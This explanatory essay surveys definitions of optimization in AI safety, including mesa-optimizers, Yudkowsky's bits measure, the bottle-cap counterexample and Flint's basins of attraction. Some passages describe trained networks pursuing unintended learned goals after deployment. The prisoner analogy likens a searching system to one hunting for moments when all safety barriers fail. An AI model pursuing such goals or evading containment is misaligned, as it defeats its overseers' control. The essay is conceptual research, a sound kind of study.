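# Optimized systems and optimizing systems: bottle caps, thermostats and basins of attraction

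## The difference between being optimized and optimizing

Optimization is searching for, or moving towards, whatever scores well on some criterion. An optimized system has a form that a designer, natural selection or a training process selected because it scores well. Kitchen knives and trained neural networks are both optimized systems. An optimizer is a system that itself optimizes, but AI safety researchers disagree about which systems count as optimizers. Trained networks are the difficult case because they have been optimized and may or may not also optimize.

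In 2018, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan described how an engineer could miss this difference. The engineer uses deep reinforcement learning to train a controller, a neural network that takes in an observation and returns an action. This method adjusts the network by trial and error until its actions earn a high numerical reward. The engineer knows that training was an optimization process, but doesn't realize that the controller now runs another one, in which it scores possible actions by some metric and picks the highest-scoring one. So far that metric has followed the reward closely. In an unfamiliar situation it may stop doing so, and the controller would then steer competently towards an outcome nobody wanted.

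### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

A year later, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms now usually used for Filan's worry. One of its examples is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The agent's reward is an objective function, a rule that gives each option or state a score. Here the score is 1 if the agent has reached a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes are red, so a different function, which gives 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise, produces the same scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, go to the red objects, or get lost. Getting lost would be less worrying than going to the red objects.

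A system's configuration space is the set of all states it could be in, as the analyst chooses to describe them. For the maze agent, this could be the set of squares it can stand on. An analyst who worries about faulty hardware would also include the contents of the agent's memory, which gives the same agent vastly more states. The choice matters because a target that fills a tenth of a small space may fill only a tiny fraction of a large one.

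Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. It searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes, for settings that do better on its criterion, the base objective. The base optimizer is usually some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the resulting network itself runs an optimization process, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is the mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the extra optimizer is one level below the training process instead of one level above it. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it.

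Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody chooses the mesa-objective, because training keeps whatever internal criterion happened to produce good scores. In the maze, "reach something red" scores as well as "reach a door". The idea does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, applies the term to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that learn to predict the next word.

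These terms rest on a simpler distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the system's purpose and the second its goal. Every AI system has a purpose, because somebody trained or built it to do well at something, but many may have no goal. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, but it has no goal, because the designer did the searching for a good shape.

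The paper's other illustration comes from biology. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism and its relatives in passing on shared genes. Plants mostly carry out responses that selection has already tuned. Humans also make plans, including plans to have no children, which do very badly by evolution's criterion. Their goals differ from what evolution selected them for, which is the mismatch Filan feared for the controller. The paper offers this as an analogy and warns that it doesn't hold up under close scrutiny. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, was even more cautious when Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said humans are mesa-optimizers "of a form" but not a central example.

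### A check before the system runs

Filan wanted a definition of optimization that a person could apply to an algorithm's source code. A definition is supposed to help people avoid running dangerous optimizers, and a test that requires running the system comes too late for that.

The wish also rules out a popular definition, on which a system is an optimizer if assuming that it pursues some objective predicts its behaviour better than any mechanical account does. The best-known related idea is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Filan objected that anyone who has the source code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so the system would stop being an optimizer for that person even though nothing in it had changed. Gradient ascent is a better example of what Filan wanted, because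 a reader can tell from the algorithm, without running it, that it moves uphill on its objective in small steps.

Even if watching a system were safe, its behaviour might not show whether it is optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioral objective as the objective that an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Arguably everything has one, even a brick, because we can always write down a function that gives 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A brick performs perfectly by that function. Even a sensible-looking behavioral objective may not settle whether the system is optimizing. On AXRP, Hubinger pointed out that a network which searches for ways to satisfy an objective and a network which merely applies a bundle of rules of thumb can act identically on all the training data, but may act very differently on other inputs.

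Inspecting a system's internals can also mislead. In the same interview, Filan proposed a deliberately perverse program for crossing a maze. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and its function "my_maximizer" returns the option with the lowest value. Someone who read only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, when it actually finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one the names suggest, so an inspector needs to understand the implementation. A trained neural network is even harder to inspect, because its "source code" consists mostly of unlabelled parameters.

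Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that no formal specification of optimization existed, so software verification methods had nothing to check a system against. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They examine a behavioural measure of how well a system's choices can be predicted by assuming it has a goal, using the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and the measure cannot distinguish pursuit from aimless wandering. They think tests of internal states have a similar problem, because such tests must still distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

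This seems to me-too-fine a grain for Filan's purposes.

An engineer can often ask whether a controller runs a search without first working out its exact objective. Some evidence suggests that people can answer this narrower question, at least for small networks. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They traced in its weights how it extends and prunes plans, though nobody had programmed a planner into it. This was slow work on a network that other researchers already suspected of planning, and it is far from a general test.

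### Three definitions

The improbability definition comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this definition, a result reflects optimization to the extent that it ranks higher in some order of preference than would be likely by default. The amount of optimization, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all possible outcomes to those at least as good as the one achieved, so a one-in-1,024 result amounts to 10 bits.

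Hubinger and colleagues give an internal-search definition: a system is an optimizer if it searches through options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how its results look from outside.

Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, proposed the robust-convergence definition in 2020. Under this definition, optimization is a system's tendency to reach a small target set of states from a larger basin of attraction (all the starting states that lead there), despite disturbances along the way. Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems, machine and surroundings together, and calls those that meet it optimizing systems.

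Only the internal-search definition has the form Filan asked for, because it concerns the algorithm alone. Yudkowsky's measure requires an outcome and an order of preference. Flint's criterion concerns how a system moves through its configuration space. An analyst could sometimes work out this movement from the governing equations, but would probably have to disturb a complicated system and see what happens.

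### What depends on the choice

A definition of "optimizer" is too wide if it includes anything that reliably produces an unusual result. Bottle caps, bricks and every trained network would then qualify, so an engineer would learn nothing from the warning that a network might turn out to be an optimizer.

A narrow definition has the advantage that people can reason about when training would produce the thing defined. Hubinger gave this as a main reason for defining optimizers by their internals, and the 2019 paper contains a small model of the kind of argument he had in mind. Let the base optimizer have P bits of optimization to spend, and let the environment consist of N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) bits. The base optimizer spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits over the N situations, while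 the network can apply its own x bits afresh in each one. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If each further bit of internal optimization takes more training than the last, the best x is the point at which one more would take N bits of training, provided that enough training is available to reach it. The more varied the environment, the more useful it is to build a network that searches. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need one, because a few fixed rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it doesn't address whether gradient descent can find such a network. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could set up the calculation for "systems that look like optimizers".

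A narrow definition of optimizing that requires search excludes systems that steer without searching. Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* describes a small network trained in a simple game of chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good stand-in for earning the reward. The network could do this by following the wall until a key is in sight, then moving towards it, without comparing plans or storing an explicit objective. Yet if it kept collecting keys where they had become useless, its designers would have the problem that the term "mesa-optimizer" was supposed to capture. A tool for extracting the network's internal objective would not help them, because the network would not contain one.

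Barnett also argued that humans fail the definition, because people mostly act on habit and weigh three or four alternatives at most. This part of his case is weaker. A commenter on his post compared two prisoners. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans to escape, while Bob spends an hour a day planning his escape and otherwise lives as Carol does. Five independent barriers that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty. They are less reliable against Bob, because he looks for the moment when all five fail together. A system that searches for one hour a day can be nearly as dangerous as one that never stops, so occasional search is reason enough to apply the term.

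The network with the keys is a harder case. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which describes a system that is trained for one thing but after deployment does something else that is worse than failing completely. A co-author of the 2019 paper was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but thought Barnett's term discarded too much because it doesn't refer to goals. Abram Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, uses "mesa-search" for networks that run an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, and "mesa-control" for a broader class that also includes networks that steer effectively by simpler means.

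How many trained networks count as optimizers depends on which of these definitions one uses. When Filan asked on AXRP how often the networks people train are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had "no idea". He guessed that most systems at the time were not, but applying the definition required knowing whether a network was doing a search, and researchers in 2021 had almost no way to find out.

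## The bottle cap and measures of improbability

Yudkowsky's improbability definition avoids that difficulty, because an analyst can apply it without knowing how a system works internally. *Optimization* (2008) sets out the definition using the example of a Toyota Corolla. A car contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would give a working vehicle, let alone one as good as the Corolla. The Corolla is optimized because its designers had to hit a tiny target in a huge space of possible designs, though it is not optimal, since better cars are possible.

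Counting outcomes is enough to put this in bits only if all of them are equally likely. The general formula uses a default distribution, which is the probability that each outcome would have had if nothing had been optimizing. To score an outcome x, add up the default probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as x, including x itself, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total:

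bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several such measures, describes someone who achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. A score of 20 bits means that the chance of an outcome at least as good was about one in a million. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the scores of independent outcomes add.

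### Scoring the cap

Suppose an open bottle of water stands in a busy kitchen for a month. The water could evaporate or someone could knock the bottle over, so the probability that it still holds its water at the end is 1 in 1,024. With a cap on, the water stays in. Since −log₂(1/1,024) is 10, the cap scores 10 bits. A game-playing program that examines 1,024 equally likely moves and picks the best one also scores 10 bits, but most people would call only the program an optimizer.

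The cap's score depends on the default. Bottled water normally comes with a cap, so an analyst could reasonably take the capped bottle as the default. If a capped bottle keeps its water with probability 0.999, the same cap and the same result score −log₂ 0.999, or about 0.0014 bits.

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether this makes the measure subjective. One objected that probabilities exist in an observer's head, so for someone who knew everything, nothing would count as an optimizer. A reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If its owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot tidies it, the robot scores 11 bits. The score rises if the owner becomes surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy, so more knowledge does not always push the score towards zero. Anyone who dislikes imagined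 alternatives can run an experiment by setting up the same mess twice, once with the robot and once without it.

The experiment answers the charge of subjectivity well, but it makes the bottle cap a bigger problem. Someone could fill two thousand bottles, cap half of them, and come back in a month to measure the cap's 10 bits experimentally. A crate of 100 capped bottles, all still full, would score 1,000 bits, even though nobody had designed anything since the first cap.

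The measure also ignores how anyone reached the result. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a commenter described writing out ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a program of a few lines that prints one of them scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores lower, because many more sequences qualify.

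### The counterexample and the simplicity reply

Filan published the bottle cap as a counterexample in 2018, crediting Abram Demski, who had thought of it in conversation. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective comes out much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water meets that condition, even though it is only a rigid object and its designer did the optimizing.

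As a small repair, one commenter suggested that a high score could show that a system is "downstream from an optimizer", meaning that an optimizer somewhere in its history produced it. This fits the cap well and is close to how Yudkowsky used the idea. Someone who found alien cables that were flexible, high-temperature superconductors could infer that an optimization process had produced them, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Filan answered that the repaired definition still covers too much. Without the Earth's crust there would be no Holiday Inns, but the crust is not downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then added the condition that the system must be causally downstream of the optimizer, and conceded that there were probably other conditions.

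In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky included a restriction on his measure that deals with the cap more directly. He wrote that describing something as an optimizer is justified only if no better description avoids mentioning optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no reason to add that it wants to come up heads. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, does justify the description, because an opponent can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves. The cap is like the coin, because "a rigid object of this shape" is enough to predict everything it does. Filan accepted that the cap therefore isn't an optimizer under Yudkowsky's full definition. He called it a less than compelling counterexample and offered his own liver as a harder one.

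Filan was still uncomfortable with the restriction, because under it, too, a system could stop being an optimizer for anyone who had its source code. When a commenter argued that things stop looking like agents once people understand them, Filan gave the example of UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Even if he understood a machine running UCB down to the physical level and could build another one, it would still seem to him to be running an optimization algorithm. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post similarly called a program that plays provably perfect checkers the most powerful optimizer possible for checkers from the opening position, and considered it irrelevant that the program is deterministic.

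Filan's position is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to inspect neural networks. Yudkowsky openly called his restriction epistemic, meaning that it depends on what the observer can work out, and he accepted that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat humans as optimizers. Under this restriction, an engineer who came to understand a planning network completely would have to stop calling it an optimizer, even though she would then know that it plans.

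### Optimizers with low scores

The score can also be much too low. Another commenter on the 2008 post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next flip. This has about an even chance of happening by default, so success scores about 1 bit. The score is the same if the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell around the sun to power an endless check that the coin is gone.

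Filan later found a way to reduce an optimizer's score almost to zero. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment philosophers use to question whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In one version, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible, because the chip never did anything.

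In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player imagines what would follow from various moves and chooses the ones that make a win more likely. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he plays very badly or vanishes. If random play would win one game in a million, a win counts as about 20 bits. But with Shin there, removing or scrambling the player means that Shin plays instead. If Shin wins 99% of such games, the same win counts as less than 0.02 bits. Removing the player would improve his side's chances, so a definition based on what would happen without him might even imply that he is optimizing to lose, although he chooses his moves exactly as he would if Shin weren't there.

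A reply to Filan's post questioned whether the case works. If the player wanted only for his side to win, keeping his seat was a mistake, and it makes sense to mark him down for it. If he instead wants to win by himself, Shin's presence is irrelevant to the score. The reply also pointed out that the player doesn't know Shin is there, which is a difficulty for this defence. It described a woman who has lived her whole life in a room with one button. Everyone has assured her, with apparent proof, that the button creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it often, and an observer who looks only at results would conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to judge her actions by what she believes. That may well be the right approach, but it requires looking inside the agent, which the improbability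 definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Attempts to repair the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* and a sequel published in August 2023 addressed a different weakness. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. The posts were an attempt to find a measure that uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

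The order-only measure can give the worse of two actions the higher score. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of one third. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores −log₂(2/3), about 0.58 bits. Another action gives a fifty-fifty chance of the best or the worst outcome. Its expected utility is 2, but its average score is half of log₂ 3, about 0.79 bits.

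One attempted fix measured the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utility counted up from the worst outcome. This failed because anyone could add a terrible outcome with zero probability to the list. Avoiding that outcome would then account for nearly all the expected utility, pushing every score towards zero.

The sequel therefore began from the properties that a good measure should have. Let p be the default distribution, q the distribution of outcomes that an action leads to, and u the utility function. The six formal requirements were:

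- Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- An action with a higher expected utility than another has a higher score.
- If an action is a lottery between two others, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by the odds.

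Rescaling and shifting should make no difference because a utility function, like a temperature scale, has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero.

A short proof shows that these requirements leave very little room. The lottery requirement means that an action's score must be an average of scores for individual outcomes. Those outcome scores must also rank all actions exactly as expected utility does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank every lottery in the same way can differ only in their unit and their zero. The outcome scores are therefore the original utilities on a new scale, with the zero set so that the default scores nothing. A simple measure that satisfies all six requirements is

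(expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed reference outcomes and x₁ is the better one. The posts had hoped for something that would do for optimization what Claude Shannon's measure did for information, and this is just expected utility in different units. The proof leaves open whether some cleverer choice of scale could be more interesting, but it narrows the search considerably.

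Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, suggested dropping the lottery requirement. Under his measure, an action gets credit only for the disturbance to the world that its result required. The measure is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to any distribution p′ with at least as much expected utility as the action achieved. This divergence, Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/p′(x)), is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An action that greatly disturbs the world for a small improvement gets credit only for the small improvement. Garrabrant's formula covers actions that make things better, and the sequel added a matching one for actions that make things worse.

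*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes a newer, related measure based on physics. It defines intelligence as the proportional increase in the probability of outcomes that are rare under "passive dynamics" but still valid in the domain. The outcomes must be valid because random noise also produces rare outcomes. If the valid set has a probability of δ under passive dynamics and the system raises it to P, the score is (P − δ)/δ.

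In the table, an open bottle keeps its water with probability 1/1,024 and a capped bottle with probability 0.999. Utility is 1 if the water stays in and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measure | Cap's score if the default is an open bottle | Cap's score if the default is a capped bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged over outcomes | 9.99 | 0.001 |
| Rescaled expected utility | 0.998 | 0 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance, in bits | 9.94 | 0 |
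| Chattopadhyay's proportional increase | 1,022 | 0 |

None of the newer measures solves the problem with the cap, which is that it gets a positive score at all. They change how much a better result adds to the score. Chattopadhyay assigns passive systems a score of zero, but someone must first decide which systems are passive. He also proves that, under certain assumptions, a high score requires an accurate internal simulation of the rare outcomes. The theorem concerns the increase that a system could achieve according to its own simulation, so it doesn't rule out a score of 1,022 for a cap that has no simulation.

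### Finding the agent before removing it

Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, raised a more basic objection to the default distribution. In an example he took from Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend's driving, the visitor might compare it with turning at random at every junction, but that comparison doesn't come from the visitor's real beliefs. The visitor expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns, because the friend knows the way. To model the driver as random, the visitor has to forget that the friend is a capable agent while keeping every other belief fixed.

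It is usually easy for people to imagine a situation without the agent. Demski doubted that anyone could write down a general procedure for doing so, because the procedure would have to find the agent before removing it. He concluded that Yudkowsky's measure works better as a check on an agent that someone has already located than as a way of locating one. Another researcher replied that such comparisons feel natural. He said that people who climb a hill expecting forest and find a grid of suburban houses know at once that something has been optimizing, and that they can judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do. Demski agreed about the everyday cases but still doubted that there was satisfactory mathematics behind them.

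His objection also applies to some more sophisticated measures. Matt MacDermott, who worked on the 2023 posts, later developed a measure of goal-directedness with other colleagues. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines it for causal models and for Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a decision-maker acting step by step. A Markov decision process already lists the decision-maker's possible actions, so somebody must have identified the decision-maker before applying the measure.

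It is easy to identify what to remove in the case of a bottle cap, but a trained neural network has several candidates, and the choice affects how many optimizers there seem to be. One option is to compare the whole network with a random setting of its parameters. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) does almost exactly this for classifiers, defining information content as the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the probability that randomly drawn parameters fit the training data. Apart from using natural logarithms, this is Yudkowsky's formula with "fits the data" as the target. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability that random parameters land in the region around a given network where behavior stays similar. They found that the negative logarithm of this probability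 rises as language models train.

Every successfully trained network should therefore score well on this kind of test, just as every working car does. The score reflects the optimization done during training, and a network that searches through plans could get the same score as one that applies fixed rules.

Analysts can instead remove one component of a larger AI system and see how much worse the system does. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures a component's value by how many bits it saves in encoding the right answer. This has an advantage over counting successes, because a component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ contributes 90 bits even though the system still almost always fails. In one test, which involved filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, a template from a related protein saved 83.85 bits per sequence. The paper claims only that the template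 is valuable, which is correct. Anyone who took those bits as a sign of an optimizer would have to count the template as one, although it is a piece of data that does nothing by itself.

### Trivial objectives and a cleverer cap

All these measures assume that the analyst knows which outcomes the system is supposed to prefer. If the analyst can choose the preferences after seeing the outcome, a bottle cap or a brick can look like a perfect optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and a cracked cap that lets all the water out meets that objective as well as a sound one does.

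Under Yudkowsky's formula, such objectives give large scores to arbitrary outcomes. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares the resulting sequence the preferred one, the result scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky guarded against this by asking whether a description of the preferences makes the whole account shorter. Describing an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, as many as the description then saves in predicting the result. By contrast, "The water stays in the bottle" is a short description that predicts what will happen to thousands of bottles. The test therefore rules out the cap's trivial objective but not the sensible one, and only the disputed simplicity reply stops the cap from counting as an optimizer.

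*Defining optimization*, a research wiki page by Alex Altair, lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases for any formal definition. Adding a cap is a tiny change that greatly reduces the number of states the water can end up in, but few people would call the cap an optimizer or a stationary capped bottle an optimizing system. Flint agrees, and *The ground of optimization* presents robust convergence as a definition that handles Filan's cases correctly.

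A commenter on Filan's original post had already proposed something similar: that a genuine optimizer does its job in a much larger set of circumstances than an ordinary bottle cap does, including hostile ones. The commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, dedicated to staying on its bottle and equipped with manufacturing arms. In an ordinary kitchen, this cap and a plastic one would do equally well, and a measure of improbability would give both the same 10 bits. But anyone could unscrew the plastic cap, while no human could remove the superintelligent one.

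Another commenter asked how anyone would count or weight circumstances, since boulders outperform people in some realistic ones. A boulder will stay on a particular spot on a mountainside through storms that would drive any human guard away. But if someone rolled the boulder ten metres downhill, it would stay there, while the superintelligent cap would try to get back onto its bottle.

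## The ball in a valley and basins of attraction

Under Flint's robust-convergence definition, the superintelligent cap differs from the boulder because it tries to get back onto its bottle. Flint's simplest physical example of such a return is a ball in a small valley. Wherever in the valley someone puts the ball, it rolls to the bottom, and if someone knocks it partway up the side, it rolls back.

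A system is an optimizing system if it tends to move into a target set of states from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, and still tends towards that target set when something perturbs it along the way. The target set can have one member or many. In a valley with several hollows, a push may send the ball into a different hollow, but the ball still ends up in the target set if that set includes all the hollows. Every basin has an edge, such as the ridge around the valley, and a ball placed beyond it will roll somewhere else.

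### The definition in symbols

Flint stated the definition in words, but it translates easily into symbols. Let X be the configuration space, let μ(S) be the size of a set of states S, and let fₜ(x) be the state that the system reaches after time t if it starts in state x and nothing interferes. The target set A lies inside the basin B, which lies inside X. The system is an optimizing system if:

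- from every x in B, fₜ(x) eventually enters A and stays there;
- μ(A) is smaller than μ(B), and preferably much smaller;
- when a perturbation from some stated range moves the system to a new state on its way to A, the new state is still in B.

In the discussion under the essay, Flint suggested judging the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. In bits, this narrowing is

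log₂(μ(B) / μ(A)).

Suppose the valley is 1 metre wide and the ball always settles in the lowest centimetre. The basin is 100 times as wide as the target, which gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same figure if the ball is equally likely by default to be anywhere in the valley. However, his formula can be applied to a single ball that ended up at the bottom, while Flint's definition requires that a ball starting anywhere in the valley would have ended up there.

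The 6.6 bits depend on how the analyst describes the ball. With a target 1 millimetre wide, the same ball and valley give 10 bits. A ball passing through the bottom at speed hasn't settled, so a careful analyst would also include velocity in the state. If walls at the edges keep in any ball moving at up to 1 metre per second, and the ball counts as settled below 1 centimetre per second, then velocity also narrows by 100 to 1. The basin is then 10,000 times the size of the target, which gives 13.3 bits.

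A commenter on the essay pointed out that Flint hadn't explained what it means to "evolve towards" a target. Either the system must reach the target, as in the symbols above, or the analyst needs a way to tell whether it is getting closer. Altair makes a related point in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, a survey of mathematical frameworks for things that change over time. Defining optimization by attractors requires a topological system, which has a notion of nearness and dynamics that vary continuously. A measure of size is enough to calculate the 6.6 bits, but saying that the ball is approaching the bottom requires a notion of nearness.

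### Robustness and the robot

The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or velocity is changed, but it tolerates few other changes. If someone reshapes it into a cube or builds a wall across the slope, it stops short of the bottom. Flint therefore adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target and the ball's possible starting places are the same, but if a wall is in the way, the robot lifts the ball over it.

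Flint calls this difference robustness and describes it with two quantities: the number of dimensions along which someone can disturb the system without changing where it is heading, and the size of the disturbance it can absorb along each. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, since a ball in a valley optimizes weakly, a ball with a robot optimizes more strongly, and many systems are possible in between. A team of builders would optimize strongly. If someone came in at night, knocked down a few walls and moved the bricks, the builders would repair the damage the next day and the house would still match the blueprint.

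The narrowing in bits reflects some of this if the state includes the obstacles. Suppose the valley may have a pair of walls, 5 centimetres either side of the lowest point, and the state records whether they are there. The target set is now 2 centimetres, because the ball can be in the lowest centimetre with or without the walls. Without the robot, the ball gets there from all 100 centimetres if there are no walls, but from only the middle 10 if there are. So 110 centimetres of starting positions lead to 2 centimetres of target, a narrowing of 5.8 bits. With the robot, all 200 centimetres lead there, and the narrowing is back to 6.6 bits. A gain of less than 1 bit seems small for a machine that can recognize an obstacle and deal with it, which is a good reason to report robustness separately.

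The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Almost no microscopic change to a ball would stop it from rolling downhill, but flipping one bit in the robot's memory could disable it. Flipping another bit might reverse a sign in the robot's code, so that it carried the ball to the highest point. Flint calls a system's openness to such changes of target its retargetability.

This makes it hard to say how large a disturbance is. One commenter noted that somebody can stop a powerful AI by flicking its off switch, a tiny physical change, and argued that any interesting measure of size would need to account for which part of the system is doing the optimizing. Altair tried several measures in *draft the optimization toolbox*. One was to change each dimension of the state slightly and calculate how much the final result changes. But a particle's position and momentum have different units,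 so there may be no meaningful way to compare changes in them. Altair preferred to start from a probability distribution over the states the system might be in and look at the range of results. For the ball, this means that robustness depends on which disturbances the analyst thinks likely, and the robot adds very little in a valley where nobody builds walls.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist who reviewed Flint's essay, called the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that tends towards A from everywhere in B must still do so after any push that leaves it in B. This is right for a single push. However, if a child kicks the ball every second, the ball may never settle, even if no kick sends it out of the valley. The clause adds something if it covers disturbances that keep coming or that change the dynamics.

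Kosoy's point suggests a practical way to measure robustness: find out how much of the basin surrounds the system's usual states. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) does this with Lenia, a simulated world in which a fixed rule updates a grid and some patterns, which researchers call creatures, maintain themselves. A creature's basin of attraction is the set of forms from which it returns to roughly its normal one. A complete map of the basin would show every perturbation the creature can survive, but there are too many to test. The paper tests only one type, blotting out part of the creature, and reports the number of recoveries as a fraction of the creature's nonzero pixels, counted over four orientations. It presents the result as one slice of the basin. An analyst who tested the ball only by moving it sideways would also be measuring one slice, and would find the ball alone as robust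 as the ball with a robot.

### The billiard table and the satellite

Flint gives two examples of moving systems that don't optimize. On a billiard table with several balls in motion, moving one ball a few inches will probably change where all of them come to rest, and nothing brings them back to the arrangement they were heading for. A satellite in orbit is much more predictable, but a small push puts it into a slightly different orbit, and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

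These verdicts hold only for the targets Flint had in mind. Friction stops every billiard ball, wherever it is and however hard somebody hits it, so the table reliably converges on the set of states in which nothing is moving. Flint's claim that the table is not robust along any dimension leaves out the balls' speeds. The table fails as an optimizing system only if the target is a particular arrangement of the balls.

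A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, found another target for the table. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the balls would keep moving until each one happened to drop into a pocket and couldn't get out. One could therefore describe the table as tending towards "all balls in pockets" and treat friction as a perturbation that usually prevents it from getting there. The researcher admitted that some balls might settle into a repeating pattern and never reach a pocket. A low satellite likewise loses speed to the thin upper atmosphere, so it tends towards becoming scorched junk on the ground. If the target is the junk, drag is part of the optimizing system and a thruster that corrects the orbit is a perturbation. These roles are reversed if the target is the orbit.

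Flint also makes a slip about the satellite. A later passage gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into from nearby states. But a satellite pushed into a nearby orbit stays there, as Flint had explained earlier.

### Why the cap fails

For the bottle cap, Flint takes the configuration space to be all arrangements of the water molecules, inside or outside the bottle, and the target set to be those with all the water inside. The basin of attraction is the same set, because water inside stays there and water outside doesn't come back. Since μ(B)/μ(A) is 1, the narrowing is zero bits, whereas the improbability definition gave the cap 10 bits. Flint adds that the system isn't robust, because nothing returns a molecule that someone takes out of the bottle. The essay acknowledges that this restates the same reason. Similarly, a rock on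 a beach stays in one piece, but rubble doesn't assemble into a rock.

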